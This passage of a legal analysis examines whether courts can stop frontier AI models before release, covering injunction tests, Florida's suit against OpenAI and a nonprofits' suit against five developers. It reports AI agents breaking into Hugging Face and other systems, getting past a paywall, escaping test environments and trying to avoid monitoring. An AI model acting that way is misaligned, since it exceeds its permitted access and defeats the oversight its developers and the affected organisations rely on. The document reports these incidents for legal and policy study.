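Developers cannot always stay silent about problems, though. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require reports of some serious incidents, and a company that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic now does, must tell investors about material risks. Victims can also disclose an incident first. Hugging Face published its disclosure before OpenAI knew of its own involvement, and Hugging Face's investigators had already found traces that pointed to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI would have taken a considerable risk by saying nothing.

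This answer is less convincing when there is no outside victim. No one at Hugging Face could have revealed that Astra was near the Critical threshold. Incident reports required by state law go to officials, and a nonprofit may never see them. State attorneys general are better placed because they can often demand documents before they sue. According to CyberScoop, fifteen of them wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details of the incident, and Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena.

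## Can a court act between the trigger and the release?

A ripe claim gets a plaintiff into court, but it prevents nothing unless a judge acts before the developer releases the model. In practice, the ruling on a preliminary injunction decides the matter. If the judge denies the injunction, the model will probably be in use long before trial. An injunction may delay the developer so much that it changes its plans without waiting for a verdict.

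### Why possible harm is not enough

Federal judges take their test for preliminary injunctions from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). The Navy was training sailors off southern California to find submarines with sonar. Environmental groups said the sonar injured whales and dolphins and that the Navy should have finished a full environmental study first. The Navy replied that nobody had documented such an injury there in 40 years. A trial judge banned the sonar, then allowed it with restrictions. The Ninth Circuit upheld the restrictions, partly because the groups had shown a "possibility" of irreparable harm.

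Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, called that standard "too lenient". Under the four-part test for a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must show that success at trial and irreparable harm without the order are both likely. Roberts reasoned that a preliminary injunction is an extraordinary remedy, available only when the plaintiff clearly shows a right to it. He did not define "likely" as a percentage, but a plaintiff who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could hardly claim to meet it.

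Roberts then ruled for the Navy even assuming that the sonar would cause irreparable harm, because poorly trained crews would endanger the fleet. The Ninth Circuit had dismissed the Navy's worries about training as speculative. Roberts answered that predictions about the effects of an order changing a defendant's conduct are almost always speculative, and he deferred to the officers' predictions. A private developer could not expect the same deference unless the government told the court that a delay would harm national security.

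In the opinion, Roberts thought it relevant that the Navy was not starting "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects". This may help opponents of a frontier model, because a new model fits that description better than sonar did. But he was discussing a statute that requires agencies to gather information, and he did not create an exception for new technologies.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in dissent that courts had long used a "sliding scale", sometimes accepting a lower likelihood of harm when the plaintiff was very likely to win. She did not think the majority had rejected it. The Ninth Circuit later kept the more lenient "serious questions" test in *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), but only for plaintiffs who show that irreparable harm is likely. The test therefore helps a plaintiff with an untested legal theory much more than one who alleges an improbable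 disaster.

### The state tests

California judges weigh both how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial and whether refusing the order would hurt the plaintiff more than granting it would hurt the defendant. A stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. This test is easier to meet than the one in *Winter* for a plaintiff who fears a severe harm, though a judge would still want evidence. In *Korean Philadelphia Presbyterian Church v. California Presbytery* (2000), a California appeals court required a realistic prospect that the defendant intended to do what the order would forbid. An announced release date would meet that requirement, but a rumor about a training run probably would not.

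Public authorities can get an injunction before trial more easily than private plaintiffs can. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a county wanted to stop a company from dumping hazardous waste that the county believed the company's permit did not allow. The California Supreme Court held that when a government sues under a law that provides for injunctions, and shows a reasonable probability of winning, the judge should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, as a developer facing months of delay would certainly try to do. If it succeeds, the judge compares the actual harms.

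Florida's test for a temporary injunction resembles the federal one. The plaintiff must show a substantial likelihood of success, that irreparable harm is likely, that damages or another legal remedy would be inadequate, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. But Florida appeals courts have presumed irreparable harm when a government sues to enforce its police power, its general authority to protect public health and safety. If a judge applied that presumption to the attorney general's suit against OpenAI, the state would not have to prove irreparable harm, which is the hardest element to prove about an unreleased model, but it would still have to show that it was likely to win.

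Federal agencies do not automatically get similar help. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Board must meet the ordinary four-part test to get a preliminary injunction.

### Posner's formula

Judge Richard Posner proposed a way to weigh the same factors as numbers in the Seventh Circuit's *American Hosp. Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd* (1986). A maker of surgical staplers had cut off its American distributor, which claimed that their contract had just renewed itself. Posner began from the fact that a judge who rules before trial may be wrong either way, and he thought she should choose the mistake that would probably cost less. She should therefore grant the order if

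P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Harm to other people is added to Hp if it would result from refusing the order, and to Hd if it would result from granting it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a plaintiff has a 20% chance of winning a suit against a new model, that delay would cost the developer $2 billion, and that releasing the model carries a 1% risk of a $1 trillion loss. The average loss from release, Hp, is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. The left side is 20% of $10 billion, or $2 billion, and the right side is 80% of $2 billion, or $1.6 billion. The left side is larger, so the judge should grant the order.

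Under *Winter*, the judge would probably refuse the injunction, because a 20% chance of winning and a 1% chance of harm both fall short of "likely". The average loss is five times the cost of delay, but a judge who requires each element separately never compares the two. The federal test therefore does not account for how enormous an improbable catastrophe could be.

Different assumptions can also reverse the result. If the risk is 0.5% instead of 1%, the left side falls to $1 billion and the judge should refuse the order. The same happens if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, so that the order would prevent only half of the expected loss. If the delay would cost the developer's customers another $1 billion, the right side rises to $2.4 billion and the developer wins. The two probabilities may also be connected. If a plaintiff wins at trial because the model proved to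 be dangerous, 1% understates the risk in exactly the cases where refusing the order would be a mistake.

Mullenix (1987), in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, attacked the formula for relying on uncertain probabilities and making subjective judgments look objective. She also found that trial judges in the Seventh Circuit were struggling to use it. Posner had said the formula only summarized the factors judges already considered and was not a new legal standard. Read that way, it is useful because it makes a judge state her assumptions. But the judge still has to get the numbers from elsewhere, and nobody can estimate them with much confidence for a catastrophe.

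The price put on extinction, for example, varies widely. Johnson, who studied the collider suits, noted that Posner had put it at $600 trillion, "very conservatively", using $50,000 per life. Johnson used a more common figure of $5 million per life and got $30 quadrillion. When he counted every year of life until the Sun destroys the Earth, he got $3.87 septillion. He also noted that American common law awards nothing for death itself, which would make the loss zero. The table keeps the 20% chance of winning and the $2 billion cost of delay, and gives the risk above which a judge using the formula should grant the order.

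| Assumed loss | Risk needed for an order |
|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1 in 125 |
| $600 trillion | 1 in 75,000 |
| $30 quadrillion | 1 in 3.75 million |
| $3.87 septillion | About 1 in 480 trillion |
| Zero | No risk is high enough |

With the larger figures, almost any imaginable danger would justify an injunction. Johnson worried that judges who stopped every project they could not understand would become "marionettes" in the hands of frivolous objectors. Under *Winter*, plaintiffs must show that harm is likely, which guards against that. A judge with more discretion, as in California, could require credible evidence of a specific danger before considering the size of the possible loss.

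### Two calendars

Even a plaintiff who meets the test may win too late. The environmental groups in *Winter* sued on March 22, 2007, and got their first injunction 138 days later, by which time the Navy had held three of its 14 planned exercises. An appeals court suspended the order within a month, and the Navy held two more exercises. The Supreme Court ruled in November 2008, a month before the last exercise was due.

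In 2020, the California attorney general and several city attorneys waited 97 days for a preliminary injunction against Uber and Lyft, which they accused of misclassifying drivers as independent contractors. An appeals court suspended the injunction, then upheld it in October. But less than two weeks later, voters approved a ballot measure that let the companies keep treating drivers as contractors.

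Moving a case from state to federal court can take up months before a judge considers an injunction. Florida sued OpenAI in state court on June 1, 2026, and OpenAI removed the case to federal court. Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026) reported that the state called this simply an attempt to delay. By September 10, a federal judge had returned the case for lack of jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), but OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

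Developers work to a shorter calendar. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December.

| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Cassini: suit to refusal of an order | 4 days |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 29 days |
| Astra: tentative danger finding to release | A month at most |
| *American Hospital Supply*: breach to injunction | 34 days |
| OpenAI: limited release of GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra | About 10 weeks |
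| Uber and Lyft: suit to injunction | 97 days |
| Florida: suit to return from federal court | About 100 days |
| *Winter*: suit to first injunction | 138 days |
| *Heckler*: suit to injunction | About 8 months |
| Median federal civil case that reaches trial | More than 2 years |

These cases are not a representative sample, and judges can move faster when they have to. The stapler case took about a month, including a hearing with evidence, but the judge only had to interpret a contract. The Cassini ruling took four days, partly because the plaintiffs lost. A suit about the abilities of an unreleased model would probably take longer than either.

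California's judicial standards, at the end of the table, set a goal of resolving three-quarters of larger civil cases within a year of filing and all of them within two. A court could meet that goal and still reach its verdict too late, after the developer had released several models.

### Buying time

A plaintiff who needs a court to act between the trigger and the release usually asks for a temporary restraining order. In federal court, an order issued without notice to the defendant lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period, or for longer if the defendant agrees. In California, an order issued without notice leads to a hearing within 15 days, or 22 for good cause. These periods would cover much of the time between Astra's danger finding and its release. But the plaintiff still has to persuade the judge, within days, that the harm is likely enough.

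A judge may not need to issue an order if the developer agrees to delay the release until the hearing. Companies often make such agreements, because refusing looks bad and a short delay may do them little harm. A developer due to publish weights the next morning would have trouble explaining a refusal to wait two weeks.

The plaintiff would have to spend those weeks getting evidence. Slow discovery used up most of the Amchitka plaintiffs' four months. In federal court, the parties normally need the judge's permission to demand documents before they have met to plan the case. In California, a plaintiff can usually demand documents ten days after serving the summons, and the defendant has 30 days to respond. That adds up to 40 days, and the public learned of Astra's possible danger level less than 40 days before its release. The plaintiff would therefore need expedited discovery, which a judge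 would be more likely to grant for a short list of documents, such as the latest safety tests and the record of the release decision, than for everything about the model's training.

Developers will say that these documents contain trade secrets, and some may describe attacks that nobody should publish. A judge can restrict the documents to the lawyers and approved experts and seal parts of the court file. California courts presume that their records are open, so the judge would have to explain why secrecy outweighs the public's interest in access and seal no more than necessary. The public might then learn that a court had stopped a model's release, but not exactly why.

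Judges also have to understand the evidence quickly. Johnson noted that a preliminary-injunction hearing might come ten days after a suit begins. A demonstration may help more than written reports. Before rewriting the sonar order, the trial judge in *Winter* toured a Navy ship with lawyers from both sides to see how the training worked. A judge could similarly watch testers try to get past a model's safeguards.

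The plaintiff may also have to post a bond, which in the illustration would be $2 billion if the judge required it to cover the full cost of delay. Federal judges often set a token amount in public-interest cases. California requires a plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction to post security but exempts public bodies, and a Florida judge may waive the bond when the state is the plaintiff. A small bond shifts the risk to the developer, which may never recover the cost of the delay even if it later wins at trial. That may make a judge more reluctant to grant the order.

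Even after winning, a plaintiff has to keep the order in force during an appeal. In California, an appeal generally suspends an order to do something but not an order not to do something. A ban on release would normally continue, while an order to hire outside testers might not take effect until the appeal was over. In any court, an appeals judge could suspend the ban, and the developer would then need only a few hours to publish the weights.

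### What exactly would the order forbid?

The federal rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, and not by referring to the complaint or another document. Florida has nearly the same rule. A company that disobeys an injunction can be punished for contempt of court, so its staff should be able to tell from the order what they may not do.

One order against OpenAI easily meets this standard. Judge Eumi Lee barred the company from using the name "cameo", or anything confusingly similar, for features of its Sora video generator, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026). The restrictions in *Winter* were just as concrete. The Navy had to switch off its sonar if anyone spotted a marine mammal within 2,200 yards, and reduce the sonar's power by six decibels in certain water conditions. The Supreme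 Court struck down those two restrictions because they interfered with training, not because they were unclear.

The plaintiffs in the 2026 suits want orders that are harder to write. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) quotes the state's demand that OpenAI stop developing its product without "third-party approved safety guardrails". A judge would have to specify who could approve the guardrails, what they had to prevent, and whether fixing a bug in an existing model counts as development. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that recursive self-improvement and developing superintelligence are among the practices the California plaintiffs call unlawful. If an order used only those words, an engineer would not know whether asking a model to speed up some training code violated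 it.

A judge could write a workable order forbidding a developer to give anyone outside the company access to a named model, or to any version built from the same weights, until a named laboratory had completed a listed set of tests. The order would be easy to understand, and outsiders could usually detect a violation. But it would not cover internal use, and the developer could avoid it by training a new model from scratch. A ban on every future model would close that gap, but an appeals court might find it too broad, as the D.C. Circuit did with the wider ban in the bacteria case.

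## How do the 2026 lawsuits against AI developers try to solve the problem?

Florida and the four nonprofits both want to stop models that do not exist yet, but they accuse developers of breaking the law now and cite incidents that have already happened. They ask for an order governing what the companies do next. A judge who would refuse to hear a case about an unfinished model has much less reason to refuse one about ChatGPT. The plaintiffs face a harder problem later in the case, when they have to connect the harm they can prove to the future models they want to stop.

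### Florida's complaint

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, in the state circuit court for Highlands County. The complaint concerns ChatGPT as Floridians already use it. Uthmeier alleges that the chatbot helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, and got minors addicted while collecting their data, and that OpenAI still promoted it as safe and trustworthy.

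Florida brought ten claims against OpenAI. On five, including negligence, defective design and fraud, it seeks only damages. Four are for alleged violations of the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. The last is for public nuisance. The state also wants an injunction, but the specific orders it listed in June concern existing conduct. For example, OpenAI would have to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Florida did not expressly ask the court to halt new models. It raised human extinction in the defective-design claim, but as a danger it says OpenAI already knew about when the company chose to release ChatGPT.

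These claims raise few ripeness problems, because the alleged injuries have already happened and people are still using the product. Florida also avoids the objection that defeated Hunt in Hawaii, because its attorney general enforces the trade practices act on the public's behalf and does not need a personal stake in the outcome.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). The company argued that the case raised a question of federal law. Florida insisted that it was suing only under state law, but one of its claims relies on a federal statute, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, to show that OpenAI's data collection is unfair. On July 10 Florida asked for the case to return to state court, and Mealey's reported that it called OpenAI's arguments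 "frivolous" and "preposterous."

The federal court sent the case back to state court in September, in a ruling that decided only which court would hear it. According to Mealey's, the judge found that the court lacked jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law. The judge also found that complete preemption, a doctrine under which a federal statute displaces state law so thoroughly that a state claim counts as a federal one, did not apply.

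### The September motion

On September 28, within weeks of the case's return, Florida asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction. This time it asked for a halt to new models unless OpenAI adopts independent safeguards. Stan reports that the state also wants to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

The motion relies on a different kind of evidence from the complaint. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Florida cites an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software distribution service RubyGems, attempts to hack U.S. government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. It also cites press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had escaped test environments, tried to avoid monitoring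 or otherwise misbehaved. But most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026).

The tens of thousands of incidents help plaintiffs with the problem that defeated Adolph Lyons, who could not show that the police would choke him again. An OpenAI agent will almost certainly access something it should not again. But most of the incidents are minor, so a judge could accept this and still have little idea how likely an agent is to do something catastrophic.

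According to Slashdot, Florida's lawyers wrote that only "the grace of the Almighty" had so far kept one of OpenAI's agents from compromising a water supply or shutting down a power grid. By describing a near miss, they also conceded that the worst harm is still hypothetical.

### Did OpenAI ask for this?

Florida's most unusual argument is that OpenAI has publicly supported the kind of restriction the state wants. The motion cites an OpenAI essay, "An Alien Mind," and an open letter from 1,300 AI company employees. Slashdot reports that both call for enforced slowdowns in frontier development if necessary. The motion also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September, on a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term."

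The state's lawyers wrote, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," a reference to the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him up so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Uthmeier said that Altman could join the state's request if he had meant what he said about slowing down.

Christiano's remark is better evidence than the warnings Hunt relied on, because it comes from a director of the defendant company and puts the danger in the near future. But it does not identify a model, and "meaningful" could describe a 2% risk or a 40% one. Together with the essay, the remark may be more useful on the balance of harms, because a company that has called for enforced slowdowns will find it awkward to tell a judge that slowing down would cause it intolerable harm.

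But OpenAI could sincerely want a rule that slows every developer and still oppose an injunction that stops it alone while its rivals carry on. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Walker and Lotz that the company wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company." In Hunt's case, Judge Otake had a related doubt about stopping OpenAI alone.

If Altman accepted Uthmeier's invitation, the two sides could ask the judge to approve an agreed order. The judge would not have to decide how likely a catastrophe is, and the timing problem would largely disappear, though only for OpenAI.

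### OpenAI's likely defenses

OpenAI could first argue that Florida's motion goes beyond its complaint. A temporary injunction is supposed to protect the plaintiff's ability to get what it asked for in the lawsuit, and in June Florida did not expressly ask for a halt to new models. Florida could reasonably respond that its complaint listed designing and offering a dangerous product without adequate safety testing as an unfair practice, and asked the court to forbid the listed practices. An order for independent safeguards could count as a way of enforcing that request, but the state would be safer if it amended its complaint.

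OpenAI could also argue that the trade practices act does not apply to a model until the company offers it to somebody. The act covers conduct in "trade or commerce," which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing something of value, and training is not on that list. Florida could reply that OpenAI trains its models on conversations with Floridians who use ChatGPT, so development and sale are parts of one business.

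Public nuisance does not have this limit, which may be why the state relies on it so heavily. Florida calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man," and the complaint defines a nuisance broadly, as any annoyance to the community or harm to public health. The state still has to show a danger to Floridians. The suicides and shootings the complaint describes involved people in Florida, but the best-known incidents involving AI agents happened elsewhere.

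Injuries to ChatGPT's users are good grounds for an order about how OpenAI designs and sells ChatGPT, and the agent incidents are good grounds for one about how it isolates its tests. A ban on developing any new model without approved safeguards goes well beyond both orders. To justify the ban, Florida would need to show that the same failures are likely to reappear in whatever OpenAI builds next.

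A court can keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT without affecting people in other states, but an order to halt development would in practice apply worldwide, because OpenAI does not train a separate model for Florida. An appeals court might find such an order too broad for one county's circuit judge. The judge could instead forbid OpenAI to offer new models to Floridians until it had the safeguards in place. That order would be easier to defend, but it would do nothing about a model that escaped from a test in California.

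### The pause and the cancelled release

While the case was moving between courts, OpenAI stopped some of its work without being ordered to. In September it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Walker and Lotz report that the company also said it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had additional safeguards and "alignment improvements" in place.

Some accounts put OpenAI's pause before Florida's filing and others put it after. Both can be right, because Florida filed a complaint in June and a motion later. Slashdot reported the pause on September 27, so OpenAI paused well after the complaint but at least a day before the motion.

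| 2026 | In court | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Florida sues over ChatGPT | GPT-5.5 is the flagship model |
| September 3 | The case is still in federal court | Releases GPT-6 Astra |
| By September 10 | The case returns to state court | |
| September | | Decides not to release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| By September 27 | | Announces the training pause |
| September 28 | Florida asks for a halt to new models | |
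| Mid-November | The motion is still pending | GPT-6.2 Astra is out |

The order of events could affect which side has the burden of proof. Under the federal rule in *Laidlaw*, a company that stops after someone has sued must show that it will not start again. Florida could date its challenge from June, which would put that burden on OpenAI. OpenAI could answer that the state did not challenge its development of new models until September 28, when it had already paused training of its most capable models. Florida's courts apply their own rules and might give the difference in dates little weight. OpenAI had also said openly that it meant to resume, so it could hardly have promised the court that the pause was permanent.

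By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Digital Policy Alert's case tracker, *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), still listed the motion as under deliberation around then. OpenAI may have finished training the model before the pause, or put the promised safeguards in place, so the release does not prove that it broke its promise.

These events give some support to both sides of the ripeness argument. A lawsuit filed in early September to block GPT-6.1 Astra would have challenged a release that never happened, which is the kind of wasted effort courts try to avoid. But the next model came out about seven weeks after Florida filed its motion, apparently before any judge had ruled on it. In the five and a half months after the June complaint, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The suit may have added to the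 pressure on OpenAI, but the company itself decided what to hold back and what to release.

### The nonprofits' suit

The second case began on November 12, when Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the plaintiffs as online safety and consumer advocacy groups. According to Bot Mutiny, Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them. The plaintiffs will probably face the objection that they sued too early, which the state made against the pregnancy centers in the *First Choice* case, where Platkin issued the subpoena as attorney general.

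Suing five developers together partly answers the objection that an order would affect only one company, but other developers, including DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors, are not defendants.

The groups rely on a single statute, California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny reports that they call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems), the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and the deployment of certain advanced systems.

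Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs open their complaint with harm that has already occurred. They describe the Hugging Face break-in and say that developers later investigated dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar events. Their examples include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. They write that today's frontier systems are "already autonomously breaking the law and causing harm."

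They then cite the executives' warnings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. Google DeepMind accepted in a paper that general AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most mental tasks, could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity." Elon Musk has compared developing AI to "summoning the demon."

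Amodei's 25% figure is thousands of times larger than the cancer risks that gave environmentalists standing in the ozone case. However, it is one person's estimate for the whole future of AI, including systems that other companies will build. If the groups asked a judge to stop one model, they would have to work out how much of that risk came from that model, and nobody knows how to do that. Suing most of the leading American developers over practices they share makes dividing up the risk less important, but still necessary.

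### Who has lost money?

Proposition 64 requires the nonprofits to show that they lost money or property because of the practices they challenge. The obvious victims in the complaint, such as Hugging Face and the University of New Mexico, are not plaintiffs.

The groups' most promising argument is probably the one about diverted staff time that worked for the doctors in *California Medical Association v. Aetna*. The incidents of 2026 make it harder for developers to reply that the harm has not happened yet, because a group that helped parents or consumers respond to a real break-in has already spent money on that work.

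The four groups may not be equally well placed. Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online, so if it moved staff from that work to deal with runaway agents, its position would resemble the doctors'. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to warn the public about AI, so the defendants could argue that spending money on such warnings is just its ordinary work. The groups also have to tie their spending to the practices they want stopped, and time spent on how a chatbot treats teenagers is weak support for an order against superintelligence.

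California's attorney general could bring the same claims without meeting this requirement.

### Is the California case ripe?

In California, a dispute is ripe once the facts are settled enough for a useful decision. The incidents meet that standard because they are over and investigators can establish what happened. They help the groups most against the companies whose models were involved. All the incidents that open the complaint involve OpenAI or Anthropic, so Google, Meta and SpaceX can argue that the groups are asking a judge to restrain them for what other companies' agents did.

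Whether the claim about recursive self-improvement is ripe is a closer question. The groups allege that, by the developers' own account, AI will soon begin to improve itself without human intervention, so this has not fully happened yet. A federal court might dismiss the claim for that reason. But the Unfair Competition Law covers practices that a company has only proposed, and some of the defendants have announced their proposals. Altman's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a very clear statement of intent, though it doesn't specify which model will do the job.

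A judge could therefore accept that the practice is coming and still ask what is unlawful about it. The "unlawful" part of the statute covers practices that violate other laws. An agent that breaks into a server may violate a computer-crime law, although the plaintiffs would have to address the fact that no person told it to. Building a more capable model does not violate any comparable rule, and even SB 53 does not forbid it. For the most ambitious part of their case, the groups may have to persuade the judge that the practice is "unfair," which would require the judge to weigh the benefits of unbuilt models against their dangers.

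If the groups rely on federal laws, the defendants may try to move the case to federal court, as OpenAI did in Florida. The September ruling there would help the groups oppose the move, though it does not bind judges in California. Several defendants also have their headquarters in California, which generally rules out a move based on the parties' citizenship.

### A freeze at whose level?

Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups want to block further development of the most advanced AI. The natural limit for such a freeze would bar each defendant from developing a system more capable than the best one it had on the day of the suit.

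This approach is attractive because it does not require a judge to predict what any future model will do. She would only have to decide whether a planned model exceeded the existing one, not whether it could design a pathogen. The approach would also cover models that a company intended to keep for internal use, which a ban on release would not.

The defendants will almost certainly argue that "more capable" is too vague to obey, and the objection has some merit. A new model may write better code than the old one but give worse medical advice. A change that makes a model harder to trick may also raise its test scores. Engineers can make an old model more useful by giving it better tools, without changing its weights. The companies' lawyers would want to know which tests count, who runs them, and how much improvement is prohibited.

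The phrase "best system" is just as ambiguous. Mills's sources say that Anthropic and OpenAI hold internal models far more powerful than their public ones. If the starting level includes those models, a freeze on development would still let the companies release them, even though some of their own employees consider them unsafe. If it includes only public models, the companies would already have exceeded it when the judge signed the order. She might then have to order them to stop using the internal models or delete them, which is much more drastic than ordering them to wait.

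A judge could reduce the vagueness by naming specific tests, or by limiting the computing power a company may use to train a model. A computing limit would be fairly easy to check, but computing power is a poor guide to danger, and companies keep getting more ability out of the same amount of it. Named tests would measure danger more directly, but they would also give developers a reason to build models that do badly on those tests and well on everything else.

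### Judges or legislators?

The defendants will probably also argue that legislators should decide whether to halt a whole industry. OpenAI's answer to Florida, that it wants policies for everyone, already suggests this argument. California's appeals courts have sometimes declined to decide unfair-competition claims that would have required a judge to set complicated economic policy or do a regulator's work. They are less willing to decline when a case depends on what an existing law means.

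This is a good objection to the freeze, because a legislature can hear from hospitals, foreign-policy experts and the companies' customers, and can change its mind next year, while a judge hears from the parties. The objection is much weaker against the narrower parts of the case. Deciding whether a company's agents broke into somebody's computers, and ordering the company to prevent another break-in, is ordinary work for a court.

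Developers will probably also raise a free-speech defense. SpaceX's xAI has already argued in Colorado that developing a model is expression. Developers could easily use that argument against an order not to build any better model, but less easily against an order to keep test agents off other people's servers.

Bot Mutiny reported that the defendants had filed no response by November 13 and that no court had ruled. In California a defendant normally has 30 days after receiving the summons to respond, so none of the companies had to answer before the middle of December. They will probably begin with a demurrer, the state's version of a motion to dismiss. In ruling on it, the judge has to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, including the incidents and the warnings. If even one claim survives, the groups can start demanding internal documents, which may help them more than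 an early argument about the freeze.

Filing the complaint does not itself restrain anybody, so the groups would need a preliminary injunction to stop a model before trial. As private plaintiffs, they would not have the legal presumptions that help a state. A complete freeze looks unlikely on this evidence. The groups could more realistically seek an order requiring OpenAI and Anthropic to isolate their tests properly and let an outsider check the isolation. The incidents would directly support such an order.

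## Could a statute create a moment to sue before release?

The plaintiffs in Florida and California have to argue about ripeness partly because no American law makes a developer announce a frontier model and then wait before releasing it. Congress has imposed that kind of pause in other fields. A company that wants to buy a large competitor, sell a generic drug or manufacture a new chemical must first give notice and then wait for a set period.

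### Mergers

Once two companies combine their staff, factories and accounts, a court may be unable to separate them. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) reports that supporters of advance notice of mergers compared the task to "trying to unscramble an omelet." The Clayton Act already prohibited mergers that may substantially reduce competition, but companies could complete a deal before any official reviewed it.

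Congress closed that gap in 1976 with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 18a* of the U.S. Code (2017). Both companies in a large deal must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait 30 days, or 15 if the buyer is making a cash offer to shareholders. If either agency asks for more documents during that time, the wait usually extends to 30 days after the companies supply them. An agency that thinks the deal is illegal can ask a federal judge for a preliminary injunction while the companies are still separate. Companies that break the rules risk penalties of up to $54,540 a day, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a legal guide.

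The waiting period gives the government time to sue over a merger, but its claim comes from the Clayton Act. That act prohibits mergers that "may" reduce competition, so the government does not have to prove that prices will rise. A law that only made AI developers wait before releasing a model would not give plaintiffs a claim to bring during the wait.

Merger law gives outsiders less help. The agencies generally cannot disclose the filings, so the public may not know that a waiting period has begun. Private parties can seek an injunction against "threatened loss or damage" from an antitrust violation under another section of the U.S. Code, *Injunctive relief for private parties; exception; costs* (2024), but Chambers describes private suits as relatively rare. A&O Shearman's *The HSR Rollercoaster* reports that Washington and Colorado now require companies to send the state attorney general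 a copy of their federal filing. Neither state has its own waiting period, but the copy lets the state attorney general start work during the federal waiting period.

### Generic drugs

A patent holder normally sues after somebody has made, used or sold its invention. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 lets a drug company sue a generic competitor earlier, by treating the competitor's application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as an infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Pharmaceutical Patent Disputes* (2025) calls this an "artificial" infringement and sets out the procedure:

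1. The brand-name company lists its patents with the FDA, which publishes them.
2. A generic manufacturer applies for approval and certifies that a listed patent is invalid or that its own drug will not infringe it.
3. The manufacturer notifies the patent holder, which then has 45 days to sue.
4. If the patent holder sues in time, the FDA generally cannot approve the generic drug for 30 months, unless a court rules for the manufacturer sooner.
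5. If the case is still going after 30 months, the FDA may approve the drug, and the manufacturer can start selling it at the risk of losing in court.

For generic drugs, Congress made the legal wrong occur before any sale, when the product has already been described in writing and both sides know what they disagree about. A judge therefore doesn't have to guess whether the manufacturer will really sell the drug. A legislature could do the same for AI by making a developer's release notice the event that allows a suit. It would still have to decide who may sue, because nobody can look up the future victims of a frontier model the way a generic manufacturer can look up the owner of a drug patent.

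### New chemicals

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (15 U.S.C. § 2604), a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it manufactures a new chemical. The EPA must publish a notice within five working days, though it usually names only the general class of chemical. The company may not start until the EPA has decided how risky the chemical is. If the EPA misses its deadline, it refunds the company's fee, but the company must still wait for the decision.

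When the EPA doesn't have enough information to evaluate a chemical, the act also requires it to restrict the chemical as far as necessary to protect against unreasonable risk, whereas a judge who lacks facts about an unfinished AI model dismisses the case.

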